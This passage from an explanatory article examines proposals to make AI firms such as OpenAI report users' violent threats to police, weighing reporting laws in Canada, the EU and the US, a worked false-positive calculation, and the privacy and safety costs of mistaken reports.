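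Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, thinks a reporting law is possible but hard to write. Requiring companies to report every suspicion is "just not workable", she said in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). She told radio station 620 CKRM that a legal minimum would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. If so, a new law could bring other companies up to OpenAI's standard, but a case like the shooter's first account could still go unreported.

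The European Union already has a broader rule, which does not require the threat to be imminent. Article 18 of its Digital Services Act requires online hosting services to tell the authorities promptly when they learn of information suggesting that someone has committed, or is likely to commit, a crime that threatens a person's life or safety. It is uncertain how far the article covers private conversations with a chatbot.

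The closest model in the United States is the federal duty to report child abuse material, though that duty is easier to apply because the reviewer can usually see that the material is illegal. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. It does not require operators to report threats against other people.

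### How many reports would be wrong?

People who plan mass violence are so rare that even a very accurate system would mostly flag the wrong users. Suppose a service has 500 million users, and one in a million of them, or 500 people, plans an attack in a given year. If its software flags 90 per cent of the planners, or 450 people, and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else, or about 50,000 people, then fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

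Human reviewers then read the flagged chats. If they forward 90 per cent of the true flags and dismiss 99 per cent of the false ones, the police get about 905 reports, of which 405 concern real planners. The table shows the results if the reviewers are less accurate.

| True flags kept | False flags cleared | Reports about planners | Reports about others | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
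| 90% | 99% | 405 | 500 | 45% |
| 90% | 95% | 405 | 2,500 | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 405 | 5,000 | 7% |
| 70% | 99% | 315 | 500 | 39% |
| 70% | 90% | 315 | 5,000 | 6% |

A reviewer who clears 95 per cent of harmless users sends the police five times as many harmless people as one who clears 99 per cent. The rarity of planners matters just as much. If only one user in ten million plans an attack, the reviewers in the first row would send the police about 40 planners but still 500 harmless people.

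The example also shows the effect of lowering the reporting threshold. Suppose reviewers report 98 per cent of the true flags but clear only 95 per cent of the false ones. The police would then hear about 441 planners instead of 405, and about 2,500 harmless people instead of 500. That is about 56 extra false reports for each extra planner reported. If the police stop a third of the attacks they hear about, it is about 170 extra false reports for each extra attack prevented.

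Many people would accept that tradeoff to prevent a school shooting, and if these numbers are right, they have a good case. The staff would not be expensive either, since about ten full-time reviewers could read all 50,000 flags at 20 minutes each. But the real numbers could be far worse. OpenAI has not published the error rates of its software or reviewers, and may not know them, because it rarely learns whether a user it decided not to report was dangerous.

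### What does a false report cost?

The families want a lower reporting threshold than OpenAI's old one. Some OpenAI employees also wanted a lower one, according to the *Journal*. The families can argue that a missed report, which can lead to eight deaths, can do far more harm than a mistaken one, which usually leads to an unpleasant conversation with a police officer.

Police wellness checks can be fatal. In June 2020, a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed 26-year-old Chantel Moore during a check that someone who knew her had requested. Officers warned of a possible mass shooter would arrive more frightened than officers on a check like that one. Police can reduce the danger by telephoning first or by bringing a nurse, as Vancouver's police do on some calls, but a small northern town may have no team that pairs officers with nurses.

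People lose privacy even when the police visit goes well. Before OpenAI reports anyone, its staff have read the chats of everyone the software flagged, including some 50,000 harmless people in the example. They already do this, so a lower threshold would add less to that intrusion than opponents sometimes imply. Its larger effect would be to put more people's private messages in police files, possibly for years.

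People who confide violent thoughts they will never act on may lose the most. Such thoughts are common. *Homicidal Fantasies* (1993), by Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets, found that well over half of the American students surveyed had imagined killing someone. A decent reply from a chatbot might help someone frightened by such a thought, but the prospect of a police report could keep them quiet, as The Tyee warned about people in distress. OpenAI's current policy must already deter a few people.

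Others would move to a model that nobody monitors. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the files needed to run it, and use it with no company reading the chats. The people most likely to do this are those with a definite plan and something to hide, so a strict reporting rule could lose some of the users it is most meant to catch. But such people are not always so careful. The shooter opened a second OpenAI account after the company closed her first for violence.
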